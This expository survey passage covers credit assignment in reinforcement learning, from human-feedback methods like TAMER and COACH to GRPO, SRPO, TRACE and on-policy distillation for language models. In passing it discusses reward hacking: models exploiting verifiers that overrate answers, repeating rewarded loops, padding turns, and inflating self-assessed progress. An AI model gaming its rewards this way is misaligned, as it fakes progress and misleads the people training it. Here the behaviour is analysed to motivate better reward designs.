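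Trainers of the planning programs did not cut the rewards for early moves any more than trainers of the other programs did. In one experiment, the planning programs received slightly larger rewards than the trial-and-error ones. This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that people gave far-sighted robots mostly punishment. But a robot that goes round in circles makes more wrong moves, so even a trainer who never changed strategy would punish it more. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing feedback for the same correct moves. Still, their trainers saw at most 100 moves, and might have adapted with more time or an explanation of how the program learned.

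Much human feedback takes the form of evaluation but is meant as instruction. A reward often means "that was the right move", and once the learner has tried the right action, such a reward identifies it as clearly as naming it would. A program that maximises the sum of these rewards treats them as amounts to accumulate, when the trainer meant them to show which action was right.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar argument about how people learn from each other. Its example is a toddler whose mother encourages her attempts to open a box and then leaves the room. The child keeps trying because she took her mother's smiles as a sign that she was on the right track. If she were only working for smiles, she should lose interest once her mother left. A TAMER program also continues after its trainer leaves, because it acts on stored predictions of what the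 trainer would approve of.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

TAMER assumes that an action deserves much the same feedback however well the program is doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people instead rate an action higher when it improves on the program's earlier behavior. Online workers watched a virtual dog walk to a goal three times and rated every step from −50 to 50. On the first two walks, the dog either cut through forbidden cells, took a permitted but roundabout route, or took the best route. On the third walk, it always took the roundabout route. The first step of that walk received an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had previously cut through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

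MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what theorists call the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ under the current policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner takes action $a$ first and then follows that policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 1. Once the learner nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −1 and the best has an advantage of about 0. A trainer whose feedback accurately reflected the advantage would therefore praise the middle action at first, criticise it later, and eventually stop commenting on the best one.

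Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer's feedback $f$ directly into a policy gradient:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,f\,\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$$

This is REINFORCE with a baseline, except that the trainer's judgement replaces the return minus the baseline. Without feedback, the policy doesn't change, which is right if the trainer is satisfied. Some versions of TAMER treat silence as a score of 0, so the score they predict for a well-learned action falls when the trainer stops praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER could unlearn behaviour in this way when they trained a robot.

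Feedback based on accurate advantages would also be safe for a learner that maximises reward. In the corridor, the advantages under a policy of always moving right match the rewards from potential-based shaping with the true values as the potential, so the learner gains nothing by repeating a loop. Positive cycles arise because people keep rewarding correct moves that the learner has already mastered.

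The evidence on fading praise only partly supports the advantage account. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that people training TAMER programs give plenty of feedback early on and very little later. Tiredness could explain this, but they also describe an experiment in which a program was designed to perform worse whenever feedback became rarer. Its trainers then gave more feedback, which tiredness alone would not explain. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with seven perfect days, rewards for correct moves fell steadily but were still about 0.4 at the end, when the true advantage was 0.

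Trainers can't see the learner's current policy directly, so they also have to judge it, and they seem to do this well. In Ho and colleagues' experiment 2a, ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They put human reaction times at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, or about 6 to 24 of the robot's decisions. COACH assigns feedback to the decision made a fixed number of steps earlier and uses eligibility traces to spread it over the decisions before that one. Trainers could choose among traces that faded at different rates, which determined how far back their feedback applied. A later version, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent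 Human Feedback* (2019), learned from raw images from the game Minecraft.

A designer can't be sure which kind of feedback a particular trainer will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with feedback that represents a reward, an advantage or the correctness of an action. They found that it could settle on a poor policy with any of the three, and proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for each type.

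### The cost of scores, corrections and demonstrations

The maze experiments give a rough comparison of how much of a trainer's time scoring and demonstrating take. Each move took about 0.8 seconds, so a robot that reached the water five times within the limit of 300 moves took between about 75 seconds and four minutes of its trainer's time. Someone steering the robot along the best route at the same speed would have needed about 15 seconds. But a single demonstration covers only the cells on that route, while the successful far-sighted robots could nearly always find the water from elsewhere in the maze. Demonstrating also requires a person who can do the task, which is harder when the task is controlling a helicopter or a robot with many joints.

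Recent robot studies have measured some of the effort that teaching by feedback takes. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people taught a robot by answering questions about which behaviour they preferred, and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Their average rating for physical demand was 3.8, compared with 31.7 for 12 people in an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving it by hand. There was no sign that answering questions took more mental effort. Other differences between the two studies may have contributed to these results. The questionnaire measures how demanding the work feels, not how long it takes.

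When people compare two attempts, they may spend most of their time watching them. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a system in which people watch two videos of a robot and say which is better in several respects, some of which they name themselves. This collected judgements about 1.85 times as fast as asking for one overall preference per pair. If watching a pair takes 20 seconds and each answer takes 5, a single judgement takes 25 seconds, but three average about 12 seconds each. The separate answers also show what was wrong with the worse attempt, which an overall preference does not.

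A correction takes more effort than a comparison but gives the learner more information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* defines a correction as a person's improvement on one of the robot's own attempts, so it addresses the learner's actual mistakes, as the teacher's answers do in DAgger. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns each correction into comparisons between the robot's behaviour and the corrected behaviour, and trains a value function on them. It also cites earlier evidence that when a person steps in helps a robot infer what that person wants. A designer who stores only the corrected movement would lose that timing information.

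## Language models rewarded for the answer or for each step

A language model can learn mathematics or programming without a person judging every attempt, because a computer can compare the final answer with the known one or run the program on test cases. This check gives an outcome reward, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. A process reward scores each intermediate step, such as one line of a derivation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a check exists but do not identify which step caused a failure, while process rewards give more frequent feedback but are harder to collect.

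### One mark for the whole solution

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train on outcome rewards. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a checker marks each one. GRPO then compares each solution's reward $R_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

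Every token of solution $i$ gets the same credit $\hat A_i$. Training makes these tokens more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method is close to REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, but it also limits how far one update can push a token's probability. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, training doesn't require a separate value function.

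If two solutions in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so a correct solution gets more credit when fewer solutions in the group are correct.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. A model that solves a problem half the time produces a group with both successes and failures 99 per cent of the time. This falls to 57 per cent at a success rate of 10 per cent, and to 8 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent.

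Like REINFORCE with a single final reward, GRPO discourages the good steps in a failed solution and encourages the pointless ones in a correct solution, and it needs many attempts to average out these errors. In longer attempts, more decisions share a single reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that a solution takes around 500 tokens for a simple school problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. An agent fixing a bug in a large program may take 100 turns and use 500,000 tokens.

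### Picking answers and training on scores

A verifier's step scores can be used to choose the best of many finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them. The scores can also serve as rewards for training the model. A verifier that ranks ordinary solutions well may still give poor rewards, because training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier overrates.

Uesato and co-authors (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for school mathematics problems. Final accuracy was similar, but step feedback led to fewer reasoning errors. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and co-authors (2023) found that verifiers trained on human labels for individual steps were better at picking correct solutions than verifiers trained on final answers. They used the verifiers only to pick solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

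DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) to reason using GRPO, without step rewards. According to its report, a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning, and judging whether a step is correct is harder still, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labeling would not scale. A learned step scorer would also be prone to reward hacking and need retraining. DeepSeek found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, but in its experiments their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

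Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit, published between January 2024 and July 2026, more than half of them for agents that act over many turns. Zhang also checked how 42 of the papers reported their experiments. Forty compared their method with one that gives every part of an attempt the same credit, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Ten repeated the training to measure chance variation, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers were not a random sample, but these gaps are a reason to be cautious about gains of a few points.

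### Estimating the chance of eventual success

A designer can estimate step rewards without human labels by having a model finish the solution many times from each intermediate point. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes rewarding each step with the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed from the start, four after the first step and one after the second. The first step seems to have raised the chance of a correct answer, and the second seems to have lowered it.

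As in RUDDER, the reward for each step should be the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. Jia and colleagues proved that using an action's advantage under any policy as the step reward doesn't change which policy is best, while using the expected return after the action can mislead the learner. Suppose approach A always succeeds if the next step is right and always fails if it is wrong, and the continuations get that step right half the time. Approach B succeeds 90 per cent of the time whatever the next step is. If a model is rewarded with the chance of success after each of its two steps, it can get 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 with A and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 with B, so it will prefer B, the worse approach. If it is rewarded with the changes instead, the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and A's total is 0.1 higher than B's.

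These estimates are noisy and require a lot of computation. With eight continuations and a true chance of 50 per cent, the standard error is 18 percentage points, so a rise from two successes to four could easily be luck. A 20-step solution would need 160 continuations. The approach also fails when no continuation succeeds, as on the hardest puzzles that Prakash and Buvanesh tried. It can help when success is more common. Zhang reports that VinePPO, which estimates values from continuations, outperformed PPO with a learned value function on two sets of mathematics problems.

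A wrong step can also lead to a correct answer if the model later corrects the mistake. Fan, Cong and colleagues therefore object in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that continuations don't measure whether a step is correct. This matters for a verifier that should find errors, but not for a model trained only to reach correct answers, where the chance of success is the relevant quantity.

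### Going back to the first mistake

Sampling continuations from every step puts most of the effort into steps where nothing went wrong. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), which samples continuations from only one point in a failed solution. The model divides its reasoning into numbered thoughts, and when a solution fails, the same model identifies the first wrong thought. SRPO keeps everything before that thought and has the model write four new endings.

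If the model names thought 4, all four endings share thoughts 1 to 3, so any difference in their results must come from what followed, including luck. SRPO compares the four rewards, as GRPO does, and trains the model only on the tokens of the new endings, so the shared opening gets no credit or blame from this group. The model also writes four ordinary solutions from the beginning, so it is still trained to start a problem.

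Samanta and colleagues analysed an idealised version of the method in which the learner always knows whether a situation offers a better action. If a share $p$ of situations do, their guarantee requires $p^2$ times as many samples as it would if the learner went back to a random point, and the guaranteed improvement per update is about $1/(2p)$ times as large. For example, if one situation in ten offers a better action, the guarantee requires a hundredth of the samples and the guaranteed improvement is about five times as large. The comparison assumes that the other situations offer almost nothing to gain.

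The model often misjudges where it went wrong. On programming problems, Samanta and colleagues compared the points it chose to restart from with where a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, placed the failure. About half of the chosen points were at or before the failure. From these points, at least one of the four new endings succeeded 28.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent when the retained text already contained the error.

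The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. They repeated the training three times and gave every method roughly the same budget of eight solutions per problem. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with the larger model and on six with the smaller one. On programming problems, it reached GRPO's pass rates two to three times as fast, though the training and test sets contained the same problems with different test cases. Going back to a random thought did about as well as GRPO, so returning to an earlier point helped little without some idea of where the mistake was.

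However, the larger model's clearest improvements came on subjects it had not trained on. In physics, for example, it scored 26.9 per cent with GRPO and 45.5 with SRPO, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between SRPO runs. On olympiad problems like those in the training set, it scored 26.0 per cent before training, 25.0 with GRPO and 25.5 with SRPO. Better credit for mathematical steps does not obviously explain a large gain in physics and none in olympiad mathematics. SRPO may instead have changed more general habits, such as how the model sets out its reasoning.

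### Credit for each turn of a search

Returning to an earlier point is harder for an agent that uses websites or other software. A page may have changed since the first visit, and restoring a test environment can take minutes. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to go back by scoring an agent's turns from the record of a single attempt. Its agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents and opening pages, for up to 60 turns.

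After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model reads the record so far and calculates how probable it finds the correct answer. The remaining gap $d_k$ after turn $k$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The next turn earns

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap always earns 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Suppose the gap starts at 4.

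| Turn | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Useful search | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| Same search again | 2.0 | 0 |
| Opens a misleading page | 2.5 | −0.22 |
| Opens the right page | 0.5 | +1.61 |

The credits add up to 2.08, the natural logarithm of 4/0.5, whatever steps the agent takes between these two gaps, so it can't raise the total by adding unproductive searches.

A search may only list links, so its benefit may not appear until the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns. This averaging weakens the protection against padding. The repeated search in the example now earns about 0.35, because the right page follows two turns later. Turns near the end also receive a share of the outcome credit. The final training signal adds a fifth of the turn credit to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt. If every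 attempt in a group fails, GRPO's part is 0 but the turn credits remain, so the agent can still learn which searches brought it closer to the answer.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 per cent before training, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. Turn credit helped both models, but the outcome reward alone produced about four-fifths of the total improvement. TRACE agents also outperformed GRPO agents on three benchmarks that use the live web.

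These gains depended on the settings. With too much weight on turn credit, the smaller model's score fell to 31.1, and when each turn received credit from much further ahead, it fell to 28.9, below GRPO. Most of the controlled comparisons of settings used single training runs, so small differences between them mean little. Tao and colleagues also tested a method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. It did worse than GRPO with both models, although Zhang notes that the method's developers had reported gains over GRPO on household and shopping tasks. Two long searches seldom pass through exactly the same situation, which may be why the method did not improve on GRPO in search tasks.

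TRACE needs a short correct answer whose probability it can measure. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own judgment instead. Before each action, the agent writes a brief verdict on its progress, which scores 0.1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative. The method adds the sum of these scores to the outcome reward and then applies GRPO. The table gives success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters.

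| Task | GRPO | With verdicts, not rewarded | With verdicts, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| Science experiments | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| Online shopping | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |

Much of the gain came from writing the verdicts, which also guide the agent's next action. Rewarding the verdicts added 0.8 to 5.5 points. When attempts had all succeeded or all failed, this reward distinguished between them. Individual steps still did not get separate credit, because GRPO spread one total over the whole attempt.

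TRACE's basic credit adds up to a total that depends only on where an attempt starts and ends, but the sum of the verdicts also depends on what happens in between. If the verdicts had full weight, a failed attempt with eleven positive verdicts would earn 1.1, more than a successful attempt with none. Wang and colleagues therefore give the verdicts no weight for the first 40 training steps, raise the weight gradually, and reduce it towards the end so that the outcome reward determines the final behaviour.

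### What outcome labels can teach

Fan and colleagues showed that a model can learn to find faulty steps even though its reward never depends on step labels. They trained a checker that reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them, labels each step as valid or not, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The checker gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the training algorithm, gives the same credit to the reasoning, the step labels and the verdict. Checking steps carefully leads to correct verdicts more often, so training reinforces it.

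Fan and colleagues trained a checker with 4 billion parameters on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. Its score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first faulty step, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Another version improved from 63.8 to 77.7, while a different checker, trained from the same starting model but on step labels estimated from continuations, scored 61.7. That checker produced scores without written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. When Fan and colleagues had their own checker give labels without written reasoning, training improved its score by only 0.7 points.

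Training on outcome labels improves step checking only if the checker has to examine the steps to judge the solution. One model with weaker reasoning habits became better at judging whole solutions while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut. Gains were also smaller for records of agents' actions, where a failure may come from an omission rather than a visible error.

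Getting better at checking steps barely improved a model's ability to choose correct answers. Fan and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter checker choose among eight solutions to each problem. Its choices were correct 72.8 per cent of the time before training and 73.3 per cent afterwards, though at least one of the eight was correct for 78.1 per cent of the problems. A checker can gain 25 points at locating errors and hardly improve at choosing a solution, because choosing only requires it to rank a correct solution above the wrong ones.

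An outcome reward can give partial credit. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in the right places. One version of the reward gave partial credit for the share of paragraphs in the correct position, and the other rewarded only a perfect answer. Both versions gave a single reward at the end, so they differed in how many answers earned a reward but not in when it came.

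A random ordering of eight paragraphs has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place. Partial credit therefore gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from long before the first perfect answer. With only two paragraphs, partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards are identical, because the order is either fully right or fully wrong. On a test of understanding long texts, all-or-nothing rewards led to much lower scores than partial credit for Qwen2.5-7B, but about the same scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the scarcity of rewards made training unstable, but this doesn't explain why only Qwen scored much lower, since both models were trained on the same documents, starting with the easier ones.

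### Missing information or wasteful algorithms

Jia and colleagues argue that any gap in performance between outcome and step feedback probably comes from the algorithms. Their proof requires data that cover the individual steps well, which is demanding for a language model because its situation is the entire text so far. Covering the last step therefore means covering the whole solution, as in the 20-choice task when the situation includes the full history. The guarantee is useful for a problem the model solves fairly often, but not for one it almost never solves.

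GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Without the division by the standard deviation, however, a token's average credit over all possible endings is proportional to how much that token changes the chance of success. With unlimited attempts, GRPO would therefore favour the same tokens as a method with perfect step credit. Finer credit reduces the noise, so the model needs fewer attempts.

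The experiments fit this account where models sometimes succeed. SRPO and TRACE both outperformed GRPO on most tests without anyone labelling steps, so a lack of human step labels can't explain the whole gap. But both methods use information that GRPO ignores. SRPO adds the model's own judgement about where it went wrong, and going back to random points instead did no better than GRPO. TRACE uses the wording of the correct answer, whereas GRPO only checks whether the model's answer is right.

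When every attempt fails, outcome rewards lack information that no method of assigning credit can supply. They also give full reward to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. A better algorithm can't detect the fault unless the same reasoning leads to wrong answers on other problems. This may be why Uesato and co-authors found a difference in reasoning errors between the two kinds of reward but hardly any in final accuracy. A designer who cares only about correct answers has less reason to pay for step labels than one who also needs sound reasoning.

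With a fixed amount of computation, a designer could collect many attempts and assign credit crudely, or collect fewer and assign it precisely. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares the two options, and expects precise credit to become more worthwhile as tasks get longer. The SRPO, TRACE and verdict experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters, so they don't show which option is better for much larger models.

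## Language models given scores or corrections

An outcome reward shows whether an answer was right, but not what the model should have written. A stronger model, an error message or a written critique can supply some of that information. Training methods differ in whose attempts the model learns from and in how much of each attempt the feedback covers.

| Method | Whose attempts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
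| Supervised fine-tuning | a teacher's | the right token at every position |
| Reinforcement learning | the model's own | usually one score per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | the model's own | a teacher's assessment of every token |

Supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked solutions, gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and reinforcement learning gives it very little feedback. Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. On-policy distillation resembles DAgger in that the student trains on text it wrote itself, but the teacher supplies probabilities instead of a single right action.

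### A score for every token

The student first writes an answer to a problem. The teacher then processes that answer, without writing anything, and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. The student's reward for token $y_t$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. A policy-gradient step then makes each token more or less likely according to its own reward. Suppose the problem is 3 + 4 × 2 and the student begins "First add 3".

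| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| add | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Here the penalty falls on "add", where the student went wrong, whereas GRPO would give all three tokens the same credit. The "3" is not penalized because it follows naturally once the student starts by adding. Thinking Machines gives a real example, in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, and the wrong final answer received none.

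The average reward over the student's possible choices is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when the student and teacher have the same probabilities. The negative of this average is the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Thinking Machines uses a discount factor of 0, so each token's credit depends only on that token's reward. This makes the feedback immediate as well as frequent, and lets the student learn from unfinished answers.

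The reward in the table is still a score, because it penalises "add" without showing that the teacher would have preferred "multiply". Many versions of the method compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens, or of the hundred or so most likely, so the feedback becomes an instruction that shows which token the teacher prefers.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from a model already trained on a teacher's solutions. Thinking Machines reproduces the results for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions.

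| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions only | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The gap of 6.8 points amounts to about two questions, so the tenfold difference in computing time is more impressive. Thinking Machines then ran the distillation itself, using a student model with 8 billion parameters. The student scored 60 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 problems and 70 per cent after about 150 further steps of distillation. The company extrapolated that supervised fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70 per cent, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation. For reinforcement learning, it used the Qwen team's figure.

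Both comparisons assume that a capable teacher is already available. Someone had to train that teacher, and a developer's strongest model may have no stronger model to learn from.

### Training the teacher first

A developer with a limited supply of problems whose answers a computer can check has to decide which model to train on them. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, compared training a 1.7-billion-parameter model directly on the problems with training an 8-billion-parameter model on them and then having it teach the smaller one. The teaching used the larger model's solutions first, then the smaller model's own attempts.

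| Training of the small model | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO directly | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Taught by the larger model as released | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Taught by the larger model after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| The same, with the teacher's solutions only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| The same, with the student's attempts only | 77.6% | 23.0% |

Sang and colleagues conclude that outcome scores are most useful for models that can discover better behaviour, and that token-level teaching is better for passing that behaviour on to smaller models. The larger teacher helped only after it had trained on the problems. Before that, it led the student to worse answers than the student could find by trial and error. The ranking was the same when a Llama model with 70 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion. It was also the same for programming, although the untrained teacher fell short of direct GRPO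 there by less than the margin of error.

Training the student on the teacher's solutions first brings the two models' predictions closer together. Without this stage, the student often writes tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is about −13, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

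After this teaching, scores became useful to the small model again. A final round of GRPO on half of the problems, which had been held back, raised its MATH score from 75.4 to 78.5 per cent. Repeating the earlier problems instead gave 75.7 per cent. Sang and colleagues held the number of problems constant but not the computation, so the result applies where checkable problems are the scarce resource. The student models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

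### An error message in place of a stronger teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to make a model its own teacher. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model writes a program, and a computer runs it and returns any error message. The same model then processes its old attempt again with the message in its input. If another attempt at the problem succeeded, the input also contains that solution. With this feedback $f$ in view, the model assigns new probabilities to the tokens it wrote, and these take the place of the teacher's:

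$$r_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards those it assigns with the feedback. In one example, the model had to write a function that returned all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The two sets of probabilities differed mainly at the code that set the end of the range.

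On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8 per cent with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version that averaged the token rewards into one number per attempt, which kept the information in the feedback but removed the differences between tokens. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both the information in the feedback and the separate rewards for each token seemed to help.

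However, SDPO was tested on the same problems it was trained on, with extra test cases added. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems in half, trained three models on one half and tested them on the other. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, over 200 training steps.

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems |
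|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | +2.6 | −9.9 |

With SDPO, the smaller Qwen3 model gained 18.4 points on unseen test cases for the training problems, so it had learned to solve those particular problems. Training on only about 65 problems can easily lead to this kind of overfitting, but training with GRPO on the same problems still improved results on new ones.

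Hübotter and colleagues tested models on science questions and on choosing software commands, using problems separate from the training problems. These tasks gave no written feedback, so the teacher saw only a successful attempt. The best scores within five hours of training averaged 70.2 per cent for SDPO and 66.6 for GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues instead measured one of the two models after 200 steps, when SDPO averaged 66.1 and GRPO 67.0. SDPO had learned faster early on, but GRPO caught up.

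They also tested each model on subjects it had not trained on. After SDPO training in one science, scores in the other areas fell by 7 to 17 points on average, while GRPO training raised them by about 1 point. The exception was training on software commands, after which scores rose slightly with SDPO and fell slightly with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they had trained on programming and tested general skills such as following instructions.

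SDPO also depends on how well the model can use its own feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the teacher was allowed to change as fast as the student, training eventually broke down because each kept adjusting to the other's changes. The best score before the breakdown was 36.1 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for a teacher frozen at the start and 50.6 per cent for one kept close to its starting point.

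Overfitting does no harm if the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to one programming problem at a time, using problems that the model solved in fewer than 3 per cent of batches of 64 attempts. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions. Unlike GRPO, it could learn from error messages before its first success.

### Training on the revised answer

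Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, instead have the model write a second answer after it receives a critique. Rewarding the model for good second answers does little for its first ones, because it learns to rely on critiques that users will not provide. So one of their methods trains the model to give the revised answer $y'$ to the original question $x$, with no critique in view. The update is proportional to

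$$\big[R(y')-\bar R_{\text{first}}\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

where $R(y')$ is the reward for the revised answer and $\bar R_{\text{first}}$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts succeeds and all four revisions do, each revision has a weight of 0.75. With the average of the revisions as the baseline, every weight would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from perfect corrections.

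The other method trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. A critique gives the model many tokens to learn from, even when every attempt fails. The model can also use this skill later to criticise and revise its own answers.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Revised answers | Predicted critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
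| Competition mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, scored out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Replacing the critique with a sentence that only marked the answer as correct or incorrect gave worse results, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, and the model being trained had 8 billion. Part of the advantage over GRPO may therefore come from knowledge the larger model passed on in its critiques.

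This method keeps the reward, which gives it some protection against bad critiques. If a critique leads to a wrong revision, the revision gets a reward of 0 and its weight is zero or negative. SDPO doesn't check individual updates against a reward. It moves the model towards whatever probabilities the feedback produces, so training can reinforce a misreading of an error message.

### Carrying a correction back to earlier tokens

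In SDPO, as in the three-token example, a token receives credit only for the disagreement at its own position. But "First" may have made "add" more likely, and if so, it should receive part of the penalty for "add". Agrawal and colleagues account for this in distributional DAgger by giving each token an extra penalty proportional to the average disagreement over all the tokens that follow it. The teacher is again the model shown the feedback. In a two-step task they constructed, learning without the extra penalty settled on a policy that earned 1/3, while learning with it reached 2/5.

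Unlike SDPO, the method trains directly on what the teacher would choose at each point, so a small step towards a better teacher improves the student. It can also use a teacher that supplies only sample answers, such as a person or a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden.

On science questions, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1 per cent after five hours of training with Distributional DAgger, compared with 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for GRPO. Distributional DAgger differs from SDPO in both its objective and its credit for later tokens, and these scores do not show which difference explains the gain. Thinking Machines found no practical benefit from discount factors above 0 in its own distillation, which is some reason to doubt that the credit for later tokens explains it. In programming, the scores were 48.2, 46.7 and 40.5 in the same order, but Agrawal and colleagues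 followed SDPO's test design, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on new problems.

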